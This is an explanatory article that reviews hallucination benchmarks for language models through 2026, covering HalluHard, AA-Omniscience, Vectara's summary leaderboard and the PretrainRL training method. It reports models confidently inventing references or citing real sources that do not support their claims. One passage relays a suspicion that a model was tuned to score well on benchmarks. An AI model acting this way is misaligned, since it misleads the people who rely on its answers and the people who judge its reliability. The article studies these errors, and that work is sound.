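The overall averages combine hallucination rates per claim with rates per whole response. On the non-coding questions, the rate falls from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking. These rates are for detailed answers to deliberately difficult questions, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors. Both models now have successors.

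Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal cases from 46.4% to between 25.7% and 33.5% across three settings. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% from low to high effort, but the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had almost the same average rate, 77% and 76%.

In the fields with citations, error rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes, since 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. But most did not reappear, so some of the rise may have another cause, such as follow-up questions asking for finer detail. In coding, error rates fell over the conversation, probably because the tasks narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

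### Real sources, unsupported claims

On research questions, search reduced Opus 4.5's reference errors by 82%, from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its content errors by 65%, from 83.9% to 29.5%. It reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's reference errors by 77%, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content errors by only 30%, from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The two kinds of error overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference errors from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but that the source doesn't support:

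| Model, research questions | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search halved the share of such claims for Opus 4.5 but barely changed it for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, both models cited real sources that didn't support the claim far more often than they gave bad references, so a reader who only checks that the link works will miss most of the errors.

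The mistake can be small. In an example from HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a model states that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

A model that searches the web can easily avoid inventing sources, because the search engine returns real pages and the model only has to copy the title and link. To support a claim, it must also open the page, find the relevant passage and report it accurately. Fan and colleagues found that the models couldn't open PDF files from search results, although many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that sees only a title and a summary may fill in the rest from its weights. Its weights are a poor guide to a paper's details, because the title may appear on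 many websites while the exact findings appear only in the full text.

The models' choice of sources may explain part of the gap between them. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easy to open and read, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often retrieved research papers. The comparison can't separate the effect of each model's training from the effect of its search tool. HalluHard turned search on and off in finished models but did not test the same model before and after search training.

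Developers could address content errors by checking whether each claim is supported, as the automatic fact-checkers do, and rewarding the model for that instead of only for its final answer. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and more faithful reading of the sources to reduce these errors. They are less optimistic about errors on obscure facts, because new obscure facts keep appearing.

### Why knowledge in the weights still matters

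A model with a search tool still has to decide when to use it. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly from memory and has high confidence in 15 of its 45 wrong answers. If it searches only when its confidence is low, those 15 errors remain, however good the search engine is.

Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to test whether models abstain when they lack an answer. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones, probably because the training text contains enough about a real but obscure item to make an answer seem possible, but not enough to make it right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognized, fits this pattern.

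Better reasoning may help a model notice such gaps. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained significantly more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

Background knowledge also helps a model write a useful query, recognize a joke or an advertising slogan, and notice when a page contradicts better-known facts. Larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard even without search. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5, and 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Larger models usually know more and reason better, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

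## How much error rates have fallen since 2022, and how much post-training explains

None of the common tests has a continuous record from the first ChatGPT to late 2026. TruthfulQA is old enough, but later models may have trained on its questions. AA-Omniscience gives the best comparison across companies because every model gets the same questions and prompt, with no search tool, but its record starts in November 2025. The tables Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026 include a few models from 2024 but no version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

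### One year of AA-Omniscience

At the launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived days later and became the fourth of 40 models with a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

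The table shows the leader at five points, with shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Date | Leading model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Late November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 7% | 13 |
| March and April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 |
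| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

In ten months on the first version of the test, the leader's right answers rose from 36 to 63 per 100 questions and its wrong answers fell from 31 to 19. (Astra's accuracy comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, which also gives a hallucination rate of 51%. Together they imply a net score of 44, as in the table.)

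The last row is on a different scale because version 1.1 is harder. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.1, which was near the top on both versions, still went from 43 to 46. The change of questions therefore doesn't seem to have hurt every leading model, and Carbon's 8-point lead over Fable on the new version is a real difference.

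The model with the lowest hallucination rate usually hasn't had the highest net score. At the launch, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, which Jackson and colleagues reported as 26% in their paper and as both 26% and 28% in their announcement. Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. In September 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Models of that size answered between 4% and 7% of the questions correctly in March, so MiniCPM5-1B probably declined to answer nearly all of them.

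### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon with the second lowest, 11%. Carbon had the highest net score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) mixed up the two rankings and called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

Argon's 4% is much more impressive than MiniCPM5-1B's 1%, because Argon answers far more questions correctly. Tom's Hardware reported that when Google released Argon at the end of September, it got 51% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 15%. That works out at 7 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of 44, the same as Astra's. Argon gave 12 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones than Astra, so it is the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does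 good.

Argon's net score on version 1.1 was outside the top three, so it can't have been above 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most about 49%, so it must have declined or only partly answered about half of the questions.

The fall from 15% to 4% may have little to do with the new questions, since a difference in the model's settings could explain why the figures differ. The 4% comes from HK01's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which reported a non-hallucination rate of about 96% at the release.

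### Where the comparison breaks

Even on the first version of the test, scores for the same model changed slightly over time. Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 in November 2025 and 16 in March 2026, so differences of two or three points between dates mean little.

The choice of questions also favours newer models. GPT-5 wrote the original questions, and the set excludes those that were too easy for the leading models of the time. A question that the models of 2025 missed by bad luck was more likely to stay in the set than one they got right by good luck. Later models weren't subject to this selection, which may explain part of their lead. All the questions are in English, and many rely on American or British sources.

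Training on the test would be a more serious problem. Artificial Analysis published 10% of the original questions and kept the rest private. If developers had trained on the published questions, their models should do better on those than on the private ones. On version 1.1, the 86 models compared did better on the private questions, by an average of only 0.2 points.

A developer can still train for this kind of test without seeing the questions. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the overall index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, and the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. This is close to what *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommended, since a model can now gain on a prominent leaderboard by declining to answer. But the test's prompt asks for caution, so such training may not carry over to users who don't ask for it. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg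 report in which two people suspected that Google had tuned Argon to do well on benchmarks, though their suspicion wasn't specific to hallucination.

### Summaries

Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, tracks closed-domain errors with a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a document. In October 2025 the lowest rates were 0.6% for AntGroup's Finix S1-32B and 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Day After AI's blog post *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*.

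InstructGPT's rate on closed-domain prompts in 2022 was 21%. The tasks and graders differed, so the two figures don't measure a thirtyfold improvement, but there was very likely a large one. Writing faithful summaries of this kind is clearly much easier for current models than recalling facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered about 66% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

Rates below 1% leave little room to measure further progress, and longer documents are a harder test. Artificial Analysis now checks legal work such as memos against the source documents and gives no credit to a memo with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

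### Knowing more or guessing less

The AA-Omniscience figures show how far models came to give fewer wrong answers by knowing more, and how far by declining more. The table gives shares of all questions on the first version, mostly from March 2026, with Astra's and Argon's figures from their reported results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
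| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 24% | 45% | 31% | 59% |
| o1 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 69% |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 65% | 18% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13% | 36% | 51% | 42% |
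| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 21% | 65% | 25% |

Google's models first improved at recalling facts and then at not guessing. Gemini 3 Pro recalled many more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was just as likely to guess when it couldn't recall the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign that the model might be much larger than its competitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and less than one fewer right answer. Since recall hardly changed, the most likely cause is a change in post-training, which is also the most likely cause of most of Argon's further gain.

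Anthropic's small models improved almost entirely by declining to answer more often. Between Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 and Haiku 4.5 in 2025, wrong answers fell by two-thirds, while right answers fell slightly. This doesn't help users who need answers from the model's memory, but it greatly helps those who might act on a false answer.

OpenAI's record is less steady. o3 gave 4 more right answers than o1 and 8 more wrong ones, which confirms on an outside test what OpenAI had found with its own questions. GPT-5 still gave more wrong answers than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though it also gave far more right ones. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave only 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 4 fewer right ones than the August version, so OpenAI already had a model that guessed less before its later models went back to guessing.

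Higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate contributed about equally to the fall in wrong answers, from 49% of questions for GPT-5 to 19% for Astra. Astra's accuracy with GPT-5's hallucination rate would have produced wrong answers to 30% of questions (0.82 × 37), and GPT-5's accuracy with Astra's hallucination rate would also have produced 30% (0.51 × 59).

Post-training probably contributed to the gain in accuracy as well as the gain in abstention. GPT-5, which learned to reason in post-training, got 28% of the questions right with minimal reasoning and 41% with high reasoning, using the same weights. Better pretraining might also have increased abstention by making models better at recognizing what they don't know. Comparing models that share their pretraining would separate the two effects more cleanly.

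### The same pretraining with different post-training

Llama 3.1 provides such a test, because other companies have post-trained Meta's open weights in their own ways. These are the results for the version with 70 billion parameters:

| Model | Developer of the post-training | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 19% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | NVIDIA | 16% | 69% |
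| Hermes 4 70B | Nous Research | 18% | 80% |
| Hermes 4 70B, with reasoning | Nous Research | 23% | 95% |

Accuracy varies by 7 points and the hallucination rate by 27. The hallucination rate varies even more between versions of Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest model in the family. Meta's version had a rate of 51% at the benchmark's launch, while Hermes 4 405B had 80% without reasoning and 95% with it. Post-training alone can evidently change the rate by more than 40 points.

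The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1 32B comes in an Instruct version and a reasoning version called Think. Instruct has a hallucination rate of 70% and an accuracy of 11%, while Think has a hallucination rate of 67% and an accuracy of 14%.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is more direct. Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, and a small Qwen model shows a similar pattern. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on PopQA's questions, most of which are about obscure subjects. The base model got 13.1% right and the post-trained version 10.7%. On a second set of facts, from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 20.7% to 18.1%.

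The researchers also collected each model's 50 most probable answers to every question. On PopQA, the base model's 50 included a right answer for 32% of questions, and the post-trained model's did for 24%. When a right answer was included, the post-trained model gave it an average probability of 32%, compared with 12% for the base model. Post-training seems to have concentrated the model's probability on fewer answers without adding facts, which fits the loss of calibration in other models. But the prompts resembled the plain text of pretraining, which may have put the post-trained model at a disadvantage.

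### Size and knowledge

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with the number of parameters in open-weight models, while larger models do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Google's Gemma 3 family shows both results:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.27 billion | 1% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4% | 84% |
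| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 8% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 12% | 90% |

Models of the same size can also have very different hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B answer 8% and 9% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates are 42% and 93%. Llama therefore gives 38 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Granite gives 85. Because their accuracy is so similar, the gap is hard to explain by differences in knowledge, though the two models differ in pretraining as well as post-training.

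The comparisons suggest that scale and pretraining largely determine how many questions a model can answer, and that post-training largely determines how it responds to the rest. If so, post-training explains about half of the fall in wrong answers from GPT-5 to Astra, and nearly all of it from Gemini 3 Pro to Argon and across the three Haiku models. These estimates are rough because the companies have not published results for versions of the same model that differ only in post-training, or only in scale and pretraining. They can't be extended back to 2022 because the record includes no models from that time.

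### The case for fixing pretraining

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, think abstention evades the problem. They believe the root cause is that pretraining text mentions some facts far more often than others.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements that brand A's shoes are red and one that brand B's shoes are blue. A model that ignores the brand and always continues "shoes are" with "red" will be right 1,000 times out of 1,001, so pretraining does little to teach it the exception. When someone later asks about brand B, the model confidently answers "red", even if it has some trace of the right answer. For example, when Liu and colleagues asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, was 29th in its list of candidates, with a probability close to zero.

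Their method, PretrainRL, makes the popular false answers less likely while it teaches the true ones:

1. The base model produces several likely answers to a sample of questions of each type.
2. The researchers collect the 20 most frequent answers for each type, such as the most common professions.
3. They pair each true answer with five of these popular answers, chosen at random, as the worse ones.
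4. They train the base model on the pairs with the loss

loss = DPO loss + λ · next-token loss on the true statement

The second term is necessary because DPO can widen the gap between the two answers just by making the false one less probable, without making the true one more so. DPO alone in fact lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13% to 10%. The full method did much better, as did ordinary continued pretraining on the same facts in two of the three models below:

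| Model | PopQA accuracy before | Ordinary continued pretraining | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 39% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 13% | 50% |

Qwen3-14B rose from 19% to 63%, so larger models learned more from the same training. For both Qwen models in the table, more than two-thirds of the gain came from ordinary training on the facts, and the rest came from the pairs with false answers.

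The training data appears to include the test questions. If so, the results show that the method is good at storing a given list of facts, but not that it reduces errors about other facts. To use it, a developer would have to know which facts a model lacks and supply the right answers. That may be practical for a product catalogue, but hardly for everything users ask.

The results also only weakly support the claim that this has to happen before post-training. Liu and colleagues argue that a post-trained model's knowledge is too rigid. But when they applied the method to the post-trained Qwen3-4B, its accuracy rose nearly as much as the base model's, by 22.5 points compared with 24.6 on PopQA and by 23.5 points compared with 25.6 on the Wikidata facts.

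PretrainRL did less damage to other abilities than SFT on the facts. Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a test of school math, fell from 84% to 81% with PretrainRL and to 0.5% with SFT. The near-zero score suggests that the SFT model no longer answered in a usable form, so it is a poor baseline. With PretrainRL, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks also fell by almost 6 points, although the paper reports no noticeable decline in overall performance.

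The argument about unbalanced text is still a useful addition to the one about guessing, because it explains why a model can be confidently wrong about a fact it has seen. But Qwen3-4B still missed 62% of the PopQA questions after PretrainRL, and the paper does not test whether the model would decline to answer any of them.
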